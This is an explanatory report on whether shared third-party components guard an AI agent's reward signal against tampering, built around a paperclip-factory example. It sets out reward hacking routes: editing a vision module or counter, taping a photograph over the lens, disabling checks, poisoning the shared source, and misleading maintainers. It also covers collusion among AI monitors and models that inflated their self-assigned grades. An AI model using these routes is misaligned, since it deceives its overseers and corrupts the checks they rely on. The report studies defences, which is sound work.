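# Shared third-party components as integrity checks on AI agents

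## The arrangement and the question

An AI agent is a program that acts over many steps in pursuit of a goal. It might run a machine, write software or play a game. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the goal is expressed as a number. The agent receives this number after it acts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raised it. An agent built on a language model may instead get its goal as an instruction, such as to make a set of software tests pass. In both cases, the number or verdict that the agent learns from, or is told to maximise, is its reward signal.

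Developers seldom build everything that produces an agent's reward signal. They buy cameras and timers, download perception models, and borrow test suites that other teams also run. An agent can sometimes get a higher score by interfering with this equipment than by doing the work. The question is whether the agent is stopped from doing so when the equipment comes from somebody else and other people rely on it for their own purposes. The idea has some appeal because an outsider has no stake in the agent's score, and a fault in a widely used part should bother someone who uses it. But "comes from somebody else" covers several quite different arrangements, which an example helps to distinguish.

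### A factory that pays per paperclip

Suppose a factory puts an agent in charge of a machine that bends wire into paperclips, and gives the agent one point per paperclip. A camera films the finished clips on a belt, and a vision module, software made by another firm, finds the paperclips in each picture. Twenty other firms use the same module to count screws, pills and bottle caps. The module's maker keeps a master version, the common source, and sends out updates. The factory runs a local copy on a computer in the plant.

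Metrologists, who study measurement, call such a sequence a *measuring chain*. The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines it as a single path of the signal from a sensor to an output element, and gives the example of a microphone, attenuator, filter, amplifier and voltmeter. For an agent, it makes sense to start one step earlier, with the state of the world, and end with the reward signal. In this report, "measurement chain" means that whole path.

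| Link | What it does | Who made it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | Carries finished clips past the camera | The factory | The things on it are real paperclips |
| Camera | Takes the pictures | A camera maker | The lens has a clear view of the belt |
| Vision module | Finds the paperclips in each picture | The outside firm | Its idea of a paperclip matches the factory's |
| Counter | Adds up what the module finds | The factory | Only the module can add to it |
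| Reward calculation | Turns the count into points | The factory | It reads the true count and pays by it |

The shared module is one of the table's five rows, and an agent needs only one false entry in the last column to make the result misleading. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the tests that developers use to grade AI agents: even a correct scoring function can give a misleading result if the agent has influenced its inputs.

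### Tampering and gaming

Reward hacking includes both reward tampering and reward gaming. Reward tampering means interfering with the measurement chain to raise the reward signal without doing the task, for example by adding a thousand to the counter. Reward gaming means exploiting a flaw in what the chain measures while leaving the chain as it is. An agent does this if it bends wire so thin that the clips can't hold paper, but the vision module still classifies them as clips.

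The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, includes one in which an agent should water tomatoes but can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. The paper classes this as gaming. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the same sort of trick tampering with the input to the reward function, but acknowledge that it is also a kind of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from badly constrained environments, and finds that boundary unclear too. For the factory, the useful test is whether the agent has broken the normal relation between the clips on the belt and the picture that reaches the module. Putting a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens breaks that relation, so it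 counts as tampering.

The distinction matters because an outside component can help against tampering without doing anything about gaming. The flimsy clips pass a module that works exactly as its maker intended. If anything, software that has to suit twenty-one customers may only loosely match this factory's idea of a good paperclip.

### Four properties that come apart

Textbook reinforcement learning rules out this problem by assumption. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, places the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed, since the boundary between agent and environment limits only its control. One of the chapter's examples, a robot that earns one unit of reward for each empty soda can it collects,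 is similar to the factory.

In a physical plant, somebody has to make that assumption true. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential list of research problems, points out that even an abstract reward, such as a board-game score, needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware.

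Being out of the agent's reach is therefore one property a component may have, and people easily mistake three others for it: someone else built the component, others use it, and whoever runs it has different incentives. A component can have any one of these four properties without the others.

Suppose the factory's own engineers write the vision module for this one production line and seal it in a locked cabinet. The production manager runs it and would welcome an overcount, because his bonus rises with the count. The agent still cannot change the module, even though it is neither made by a third party nor shared with other users.

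Now suppose the factory commissions a one-off module from an outside firm and installs it in a folder where the agent has permission to write files. The same manager runs it. Even if the firm wrote excellent code, having an outside author doesn't protect the module, because the agent can edit the file.

Whether others use the module is also a separate matter. The factory's engineers could write it themselves and give it away, and twenty firms could come to depend on it. If the agent then edits the plant's copy, the twenty firms' counts stay correct because they have their own copies.

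The company that buys the paperclips might send a clerk to run the factory's home-made, unshared module. She has an incentive to get a true count, because her employer pays according to it. But if the module sits in the agent's folder, she will still report a false number in good faith.

The original example specifies only two of the four, that an outside firm built the module and that others use it. The installation determines whether the agent can reach the module and who runs it. If the factory sent its pictures to the maker's servers and got back a number, the agent probably couldn't reach the module, and the operator would have no interest in a high count. This makes evidence hard to interpret, because an experiment that moves scoring software onto somebody else's server may change both the agent's access and the operator, and any improvement could come from either.

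### Five routes to a higher count

With a local copy in the plant, an agent set on more points has five routes open to it.

The agent can change its local copy or the copy's output. It might lower the threshold at which the module accepts a shape as a paperclip, or leave the module alone and write to the counter. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write one for itself, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. This is still a local change, even though it arrives through the manufacturer's update channel, because the manufacturer's own version stays the same. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, found signs of related tampering in published runs of all five self-improving systems they audited.

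The agent can feed the component false input. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that in effect tapes little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. Even if the factory's vision module were flawless and protected from tampering, a photograph of a full belt would still fool it. If the agent steers by the same camera, it has a reason not to fool the camera, because it would lose information it needs for its own work. This restraint comes from the agent sharing observations with its own reward function, so it doesn't depend on the twenty other firms. Everitt and colleagues note that it disappears once the agent and the reward function have separate observations.

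The agent can stop using the component. It could disconnect the module and supply a count from its own production log, or leave the camera dark if the reward calculation counts missing data as a good result. The cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues' example is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it might close its eyes. Engineers say that a check fails open when its breakdown counts as a pass. Zheng and colleagues analysed six standard ways of isolating an agent from its evaluation and found that none removed this weakness.

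The agent can alter the shared module at its source. It might contribute a subtly flawed change to the module's code or, if the maker retrains the module on customers' pictures, send in mislabelled ones. The next update would then carry the fault to all twenty-one firms.

The agent can also influence the people who maintain the component. A persuasive, false report that the module undercounts paperclips might get the maker to loosen it. Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent interferes with how people train or update its reward function. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves that term for deeper, more lasting effects on people, such as a change in their preferences, and uses "feedback gaming" when the agent only exploits how users already give feedback. The false report looks more like tampering, because the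 agent is trying to get the chain itself changed.

These routes differ in what anyone outside the factory could notice. Altering the common source, or persuading the maker to alter it, may change the count at the other firms. With the remaining methods, the agent could report ten times its real output while every other customer's module still counted screws correctly, so the maker would receive no complaints.

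### Early proposals

The older name for the problem, wireheading, goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever for stimulation to the neglect of food and water. Tyler's 2011 essay *The Wirehead Problem* applied the idea to machines. If a superintelligent system is told to cool the planet and asked to do so by lowering the readings on its thermometers, it may put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, which is a case of false input. If it is asked to find as many prime numbers as possible and a counter keeps score, it may raise the counter without testing a single number, which is a case of changed output.

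Tyler wrote that walling off the agent's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, "seems destined to fail" because it puts an obstacle between a very capable agent and the thing it seeks. He thought that making the agent feel revulsion at changing its own goals would not work either, since the agent could hire a third party to make the change. He favoured agents that do not want to tamper in the first place. Third parties therefore appear in this literature as possible helpers in tampering, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one to prevent it.

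Yampolskiy (2014) surveyed the proposed remedies in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, starting from a real case. Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, could revise its own rules, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to good results. One rule got a very high rating by doing nothing except finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Lenat responded by separating the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could modify. The scoring code was protected only because Eurisko could not modify it, since it had no outside builder and no other users.

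Yampolskiy expected inaccessible reward functions of this kind to work for early systems and systems below human intelligence, but he gave three objections to using them for superintelligent ones. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access. It is likely to break the protection or get in through a third party. If it realises that its designers have shut it out, it may target them. The last two objections correspond closely to routes in the factory, and neither depends on who wrote the vision module.

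Yampolskiy also considered external controls. He thought laws and regulations were unlikely to work well on machines, but that a network of intelligent machines might keep its individual members in line. He cited a 2007 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, which LessWrong's *agi chaining* describes as a chain of AI systems, each more advanced than the one before and checked by it, so that people need to understand and trust only the first. Yampolskiy added that in a system of several connected minds, a mind that got none of the extra reward could detect and correct one that was cheating. The important condition is that the checker has different incentives, which doesn't require it to come from a different maker.

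Amodei and colleagues came nearest to a general statement. They suggested making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the first agent rates highly and a human would not. They thought the checking agent would have to be the more powerful of the two, in some subtle sense. They also remarked, without developing the idea, that a system might have several pieces, trained on different objectives, that check each other. They separately proposed combining several reward functions, and warned that some bad behaviour may affect all of them in a correlated way. Shared components make that warning more pressing. If a factory bought a second counter for safety, but it was built on the same vision module as the first, a fault in that module could make both counts wrong.

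None of these proposals quite matches the factory's arrangement. Lenat changed what the program could reach. In the 2014 and 2016 proposals, machines check one another, and the checks rely on differences in reward or objective. Nobody explained why it should matter that strangers wrote the checking component or that other customers depend on it.

So the evidence has to show whether outside authorship and shared use add anything of their own. A test would keep the agent, the factory, the agent's access to every link of the chain and the person running the count the same, and vary only the origin of the vision module. In one case the factory's engineers wrote it for this line, and in the other it is a third-party module that twenty other firms also use. Does the agent tamper less in the second case, or does someone catch the tampering sooner, and on which of the five routes?

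## Arguments from separation of duties

Anyone who expects the third-party module to do better in that test needs a reason for expecting it. Nobody seems to have published the reasoning as a single argument, but its parts are familiar from accounting, computer security and writing about AI. Applied to the factory, it has three premises:

1. The firm that made the vision module gains nothing when the agent's count goes up, so it has no motive to help the agent cheat.
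2. Twenty other firms depend on the module, so some of them would notice if the agent corrupted it.
3. The agent needs accurate pictures and counts to run its machine, so it would harm its own work by corrupting them.

If these three premises hold, the agent either won't tamper with the module or won't get away with it for long. The premises are independent, so each would still have some value even if the other two failed.

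### The maker's stake

The module's maker earns the same licence fee whether the factory's count is high or low. Unlike the production manager, who has a bonus at stake, it has no reason to prefer a module that counts one paperclip as two.

The fee comes from the factory, though, and the same manager may decide whether to renew the licence. A maker that wants the renewal has some reason to keep him happy. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest in field trials of auditors. The maker may also answer to someone other than its customers. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think it likely that the US National Security Agency has secretly ordered chip makers to build trap doors into their hardware. They infer this from the agency's orders to software companies and don't document a case. Their more general point holds even if the agency gave no such orders: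 a proof that a chip's design is secure protects a customer only if the chip in the machine matches that design.

The premise is still plausible for an ordinary software supplier, but it rules out only deliberate help from the supplier. An agent that can edit the plant's copy of the software doesn't need that help.

### What other users would notice

The second premise is the only one in which it matters that the component is shared. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much sharing could add. Suppose the agent gets a fault into the common source, and the next update carries it to the other twenty firms. Suppose also that each firm has a 5% chance of noticing the fault in any given week, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one firm notices is therefore

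1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

After four weeks the chance is about 98%. A factory using the module alone, with the same 5% chance each week, would have only a 19% chance by then. Other users could therefore make a large difference when the fault is in the common source.

If the agent alters only its local copy, or holds a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens, the other firms have no chance of noticing. The probability that at least one of them notices is then 1 − 1^20, which is zero, and it would still be zero if the module had a thousand more customers.

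The 64% is also fragile, as a few changes to the assumptions show.

| Assumption | Chance that the maker hears of the fault within a week |
|---|---|
| Each of 20 firms has a 5% chance of noticing, independently, and reports what it notices | 64% |
| As above, but a firm that notices has only a 30% chance of reporting | 26% |
| The firms fall into four groups of five, and the members of a group notice or miss the fault together | 19% |
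| The fault affects little besides paperclips, so each firm's chance of noticing falls to 0.1% | 2% |
| The agent changes only its local copy or its own input | 0% |

The 2% case deserves the most attention because a capable agent would aim for it. A fault that makes the module overcount only bent wire would leave the other firms' counts correct.

Reporting is a problem too, because each firm may leave it to the others. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the burden of reporting a fault equals 30% of what a firm would gain from a repair. If all the firms reason alike, each reports only some of the time in equilibrium, and the chance that nobody reports is 0.3^(n/(n−1)), where n is the number of firms that have noticed the fault. That comes to 9% with two firms and 28% with twenty. Real customers may have support contracts that make reporting easier, but having more witnesses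 doesn't by itself guarantee a complaint.

Ordinary use is also a poor test for some kinds of fault. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that set out eight design principles for computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder warn that errors which open an unwanted way into a system "will not be noticed during normal use", because people don't normally try the improper ways in. Twenty firms that count screws all day will find out whether the module can count them, but not whether a program with the agent's permissions could change the threshold at which the module accepts a shape. To find such flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware. This works only if the design is small and simple, and a module that has to suit twenty-one customers may be neither.

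Another of their principles, least common mechanism, is a direct argument against sharing. It advises designers to minimize machinery that several users share and all depend on, because such machinery can open a path from one user to another and its designers have to satisfy every user that it is safe. In the factory's case, an agent that gains access to the common source can spoil twenty-one counts instead of one. More people might spot a fault in a shared source, but the fault can also do damage in more places.

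### What the agent needs for itself

An agent that steers by the same camera that measures its work has a reason to keep the lens clear, but this protects only the part of the measurement chain before the point where the agent takes its own readings. The agent can use an accurate picture to run the machine and then write a false number to the counter, much as an embezzler keeps an honest set of books for private use. It may also be able to save a clean copy of the vision module for its own use before corrupting the original.

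Even when tampering makes the agent lose information, it deters the agent only if the loss outweighs the gain. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 clips a shift with a working camera and 500 without one, because the agent can't see jams. If the agent puts a photograph of a crowded belt in front of the camera, the module reports 10,000 clips. The agent makes 500 fewer real clips but scores 9,000 more points than it would have with a working camera.

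The premise works better if the agent also has a task whose result it can't fake. For example, the same camera might guide an arm that packs the clips, and the customer might weigh every box and dock the agent's points for light ones. Blocking the lens would then cause packing errors and lose the agent points. But the restraint now comes from the customer's scales, a second measurement that the agent doesn't control. Security engineers call this principle separation of duties, and it doesn't depend on what the agent needs.

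### Two keys and a protected record

Saltzer and Schroeder call the principle separation of privilege, and credit R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, part of a series that illustrates their paper, quotes their argument that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens for anyone with a single key. Once it is locked, its owners can keep the keys apart and make different programs, organisations or people responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get at what the lock protects.

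Separation of duties requires that an action depend on two approvals and that no one control both. A factory that awards points on a single count meets neither requirement, whichever firm supplied the counting software, because one false reading is enough to trigger an award. The factory would meet both if it awarded points only when the software's count agreed with the weight of clips the customer received, and if the agent could alter neither figure.

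The factory can't simply lock the agent out, because the agent needs permission to run the machine and start the belt. Saltzer and Schroeder write that the biggest complication in a general-purpose system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and the agent is such a user. The factory therefore has to give it some permissions and withhold others.

In 1987 David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed rules for doing this, known as the Clark–Wilson model. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, they thought work on data security had concentrated on the secrecy that the defence establishment needed and neglected the integrity that businesses needed. They based their policy on separation of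 duties, well-formed transactions (changes that go through an approved procedure) and an audit trail.

*Commercial Security*, a text from Cambridge's computer laboratory, says that no employee should both enter new stock into the system and check stock out, because that person might be tempted to adjust both entries. It adds that the company can also count the actual stock and compare it with the computer's figures. An agent that makes paperclips and can write to the counter is like an employee who does both jobs.

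The model's main rules carry over to the factory as follows.

| The Clark–Wilson model requires that | In the factory |
|---|---|
| Users change protected records only through approved procedures | Only the counting program can write to the counter |
| Each user runs only certain procedures on certain records | The agent runs the wire-bending program but not the counting program |
| Whoever approves a procedure does not run it | The person who signs off the counting program does not operate it |
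| Every procedure adds to a log that nobody can rewrite | Staff can trace each rise in the count to a picture and a time |
| A procedure that takes in outside data turns it into valid data or rejects it | The counting program refuses pictures that don't show the real belt |
| Separate checks confirm that the records are valid | Somebody counts the clips in the warehouse |

The rules deal well with an agent that writes to the counter or edits the module, but they do less about false input. The camera's picture is outside data, and no program can be relied on to reject a good enough photograph of a belt. The warehouse check would catch the deception because it doesn't use the camera.

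The rule that whoever approves a program must not run it gives some support to using a module written by an outside party. The module's maker could act as the approver by testing the installed version on the factory's line and vouching for it, but selling the factory a licence does not count as approval. The number of other organisations using the program does not appear in any of the rules.

### Monitors who can be bought

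Dividing a job between two people protects a company only as long as they don't cheat together. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this weakness in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner can't tell whether a worker's task is easy or hard, so she hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the task is easy, which he can hide but not forge. The worker may pay him to hide it, because the owner will pay the worker more if she doesn't know the task is easy.

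To prevent this, the owner has to make the truth pay the supervisor at least as well as silence. In a simple form of the condition, G is what the worker gains if the evidence stays hidden, and k is the share of a bribe that is still worth something to the supervisor after the trouble of paying it in secret. The owner's reward for producing the evidence, w, must then satisfy

w ≥ kG.

If the production manager gains $1,000 a month from an overcount, he can offer up to that much to bribe the clerk whom the customer sends to run the factory's count. If a fifth of any bribe is wasted, the bribe is worth at most $800 to the clerk, so the customer must pay the clerk at least $800 for exposing the manager. Penalties reduce the reward needed. If the bribe has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light and costing the clerk $5,000, the expected penalty is $500, and a reward of $300 is enough. But if the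 manager's gain rises to $10,000, the bribe is worth up to $8,000 to the clerk, and the customer must pay $7,500.

Tirole's condition also raises a problem for the premise that the module's maker gains nothing from a high count. A purely indifferent maker gains nothing from a true count either, so its w is zero and any bribe would be worth taking. The factory would do better with somebody who loses money when the count is false, as the customer does. The maker's other customers give it an interest of this kind, because it would lose sales if its module became known for miscounting. But that interest covers only miscounting those customers could discover, which again means miscounting in the common source and not in the copy in one plant.

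None of this applies to a camera. It has no preferences, so the agent can't bribe it and nobody needs to pay it to be honest, but for the same reason it does nothing to protect the count. It records whatever light reaches the lens, so the agent only has to arrange light that produces the picture it wants. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, whereas a camera passes on evidence that the agent has forged. A factory that replaces its clerk with a camera therefore eliminates bribery but becomes easier to fool, because a clerk who saw a photograph taped over the lens could walk to the belt and look.

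An AI system that judges the pictures has some of both weaknesses. The agent might fool the judge as it would fool a camera, and a sufficiently capable judge might also have goals that the agent could serve. Two such judges can also make the same mistake without colluding, if they share errors from their training.

### Whether AI monitors would collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could prevent collusion among a set of question-answering AI systems, none of which anyone fully trusts, even if the systems were far more capable than their makers. Collusion is easier, he writes, when the participants are few and similar, when the plan can survive a few defectors, when the participants deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when they all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition. They can use many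 systems with different histories and opposed objectives, and set them up so that a single honest one exposes the deception.

Drexler thinks engineers would want much of this anyway. Several systems that propose answers, with several different critics, should give better answers than one system would. Engineers can run a fixed version of each system with no memory of earlier questions, so that each decision is a one-off. They can also give each system only the information it needs for its task. He argues that under these conditions, adding untrusted components can make the whole system safer. He agrees with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the argument that collusion is inevitable rests on many unstated assumptions.

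Yudkowsky rejects plans of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He imagines a system that secretly wants paperclips checking designs by a system that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design, even though the two systems want different things. In Tirole's terms, G is so large that no human employer could offer a matching w.

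The example depends on a promise that the checker can verify. Yudkowsky says this excludes human-level intelligences, but he expects more advanced systems to manage it by reasoning about each other's code. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal form of such a bargain, in which the systems read one another's code, negotiate, and adopt a single set of goals that gives each as much control over the future as it could expect. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

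Drexler had considered systems that could infer each other's existence without being told. He argued that they would also infer the existence of critics, competitors and judges unlike themselves, and would conclude that collusion was risky. This makes collusion harder for the designer in Yudkowsky's example, which would have to make an offer acceptable to every possible critic without knowing who they were. The two writers disagree about whether sufficiently intelligent systems could reach such an agreement despite their differences, and neither shows how likely it would be.

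*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues for Yudkowsky's conclusion without relying on verified promises. It compares AI systems to colonial powers that hated each other but still divided up land at the local people's expense. Those powers could negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the local people. The essay also describes a risk in using an AI system to look for hidden messages between other systems, which is that the first message it finds might be a persuasive argument for changing sides. A commenter objects that systems which partly shared human aims would have reason to form a coalition with people, as the Allies did with each other in the Second World War. The colonial comparison makes an alliance against humans easier to imagine, but history has examples of both kinds of coalition.

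Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), responds to a different part of Drexler's work, the proposal to divide AI into separate services with narrow tasks. He writes his response as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may have misunderstood the real one. He expects that either the services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. His objection means that someone still has to consider what one powerful component could do alone, but it doesn't refute the argument about collusion, which already assumes that each system is superintelligent and untrustworthy.

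Suppose the maker of the vision module replaced it with an AI judge and sent a copy to all twenty-one firms. The firms would differ, but their judges would be identical, and Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. An agent that found a way to win over one copy could win over all of them. Everyone's reliance on one product would weaken the protection he describes. A factory that wanted that protection would buy judges from several makers and have them all examine the same clips.

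### Decentralised designs

Peterson and colleagues apply the idea of checks and balances to society as a whole. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines that pursue many different ends, and they think it is safe because no one party can dominate. So they would like different parties to deploy many advanced AI systems at the same time, for different purposes, instead of relying on one system with the right goals. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers set the branches of government against each other and accepted some loss of speed and efficiency as a result.

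Their plan requires secure computers as well as rivalry, because the rules that limit AI systems have to run on machines that those systems can't take over. They list six ways to keep an agent's decisions in line with the wishes of whoever gives it a task: choose the agent carefully, inspect its internals, limit what it may do, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation, and monitor the effects. Each is meant to compensate for weaknesses in the others. In the factory, the module's outside maker could help with the monitoring, but the factory would still have to limit what the agent may touch.

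Ethereum, a computing network on which users run programs and exchange a currency called Ether, is their closest example of a component that is safer because many parties share it. The participants all maintain the same record, which duplicates a great deal of work. To corrupt it, a large majority of them would have to act in a way that everyone could see was illegitimate. The other firms in the paperclip example do nothing similar, because each keeps a count of its own products.

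Even so, the shared network's security didn't extend to everything that people ran on it. Peterson and colleagues describe the case of the DAO, an early commercial program on Ethereum. The network worked as designed, but the program had a known bug that hackers used to take about $60 million worth of Ether. Participants then moved to a new version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened, a step that Peterson and colleagues call a terrible precedent.

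The factory could copy Ethereum's arrangement by sending every picture to the other twenty firms and having each one count the clips. If the agent then edited the plant's own copy of the module, the plant's count would differ from the other twenty. Comparing counts would not catch an agent that put a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens, because all twenty-one firms would get the same wrong number.

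## Formal models of reward tampering

Several researchers have worked out mathematically when an agent gains by tampering. Their models contain only what the agent can do, what it observes and how its reward depends on both. Suppliers and customers aren't represented, so anyone who thinks a component's origin matters has to show which of these three things it changes.

### Paths from action to reward

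Everitt and colleagues model reward tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square marks something the agent knows when it decides.

The diagrams provide a test for tampering. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise the reward it observes. Both conditions can hold only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. Four such chains matter in the factory.

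| What the agent does | Chain of arrows |
|---|---|
| Bends wire | action → clips on the belt → picture → count → points |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens | action → view from the lens → picture → count → points |
| Edits its copy of the vision module | action → module's settings → count → points |
| Writes to the counter | action → count → points |

The factory wants the agent to use only the first chain, but the arrows don't show which chain is legitimate. The designer has to add this information by stating the conditions under which the reward function should work, for instance that the agent doesn't change the function's code.

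The firm that wrote the module doesn't appear in any of the chains. We could add it with an arrow into the module's settings, because its engineers chose them, but the arrow from the agent's action would remain. An outside maker therefore helps only if its involvement removes that arrow or weakens the dependence it represents. The firm could remove the arrow by running the module on its own servers, or weaken the dependence by signing each release so that the plant's computer rejects most altered copies. The factory's engineers could do the same for a module they had written themselves.

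Tampering at the common source adds another causal chain. It changes other customers' counts, they complain, and the maker's repair then lowers the count at the plant, which may cancel the agent's gain. None of the chains in the table has such a branch.

A complete chain doesn't prove that the agent will gain by tampering. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. Even that conclusion holds only if the diagram includes every arrow. If an engineer forgets that the module accepts wireless updates, the diagram will make an unsafe plant look safe. Isolating or encrypting the reward process also removes arrows, but Everitt and colleagues share Yampolskiy's doubt that such barriers would hold against a sufficiently capable agent.

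### When tampering is the best policy

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) consider an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any state, the agent can take a tampering action that brings an expected reward of 1, while every honest action brings an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. They prove that tampering is then better than any honest action by at least 1 − r.

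The proof uses a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much to the agent.

1. An agent that always tampers gets 1 at every step. The total is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no reward exceeds 1.
2. An agent that works honestly for one step gets at most r for that step. Whatever it does afterwards is worth at most γ/(1 − γ).
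3. The difference is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r, which equals 1 − r.

If r and γ are both 0.9, an agent that always tampers gets 10, one that takes a single honest step and then tampers gets at most 9.9, and one that stays honest forever gets at most 9.

The result holds for every value of γ and for any agent whose honest work falls short of a perfect score. It doesn't depend on who made the counter or on how many real paperclips the agent makes, because real paperclips affect the agent's choice only through the observed reward. Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that writes an answer, grades it and receives the grade as its reward. Such a model gets the most reward by giving itself full marks for anything it writes, and the two small models they trained did inflate their grades.

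The assumptions are strong, since tampering never fails and never has consequences. A short calculation shows what happens if it can fail. Let d be the chance, at each step, that staff catch the agent tampering. If being caught costs the agent only that step's reward, tampering brings 1 − d on average. With r at 0.9 it still pays unless d is above 10%. If staff instead switch the agent off for good, constant tampering is worth

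(1 − d) / (1 − γ(1 − d)),

compared with r/(1 − γ) for honest work. With r and γ at 0.9, honesty now wins once d exceeds about 1.1%. An agent whose honest work earns only 0.5 has less to lose, and deterring it takes a d of about 9.1%.

Shared use could therefore help by raising d, the chance that tampering is detected. If the agent alters the common source, complaints from other firms could lead investigators back to the agent, and even a small chance of detection may be enough to deter it. If the agent instead tapes a photograph over the lens of its own camera, the other firms' data is unaffected and d does not change.

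### Reducing the gain

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a machine much like the one in the factory. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the count to the agent's computer, which uses it as the reward. The agent can increase its reward by making more clips, but also by modifying the sensor or the part of the computer that receives the count. Tampering could set the reward as high as 10^10000, so it would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success.

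Holtman's first remedy is to cap the reward. The agent's reward is the smaller of the clip count and M, a high estimate of how many clips it could really produce per step, such as 5,000. If honest work produces 4,500, then r in the lemma is 0.9 and tampering gains the agent only 10% of the maximum. The agent might lose more than that by diverting time and wire to tampering.

He would also put burglar-alarm sensors around the counter and the computer, and subtract a penalty when they detect a breach. If B is the most the agent could ever earn under the cap and the penalty is 200B, an agent with a 99% chance of evading the alarms would face an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B, or 2B, which is twice the most it could gain.

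Very large penalties may lead the agent to build defences around the alarmed zones to keep everything else out, which wastes resources and could endanger bystanders. Holtman's alternative is a honeypot, a button worth more to the agent than B, behind alarms that carry a smaller penalty than the others. An agent that finds a way to fool the alarms should press this button first, which triggers a shutdown. An outside firm could supply the alarms, but the calculation depends only on their reliability and the size of the penalty.

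### Why one channel is not enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies whether an agent can still learn what its designers want when its reward signal is false in some situations. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The two rewards are equal in most states but differ in corrupt ones. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

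"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew from the start what kind of world it was in. The paper proves that if corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are reversed, so a state with a true reward of 0.8 in one has a true reward of 0.2 in the other. The corruption functions also differ, so that the agent observes the same thing in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Baking cakes instead of taking showers doesn't solve the robot's problem, because it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false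 one.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with few corrupt states and many legitimate ways to earn a high reward. They consider one agent that maximises the reward it observes and another that tries to maximise the true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence. In the worst case, with 100 states that might be corrupt, both agents lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. The second agent fails despite pursuing the true reward because it has no data to identify which states are corrupt.

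Without decoupled feedback, an agent can learn the value of a state only while it is in that state. The robot can learn what the shower is worth only in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile.

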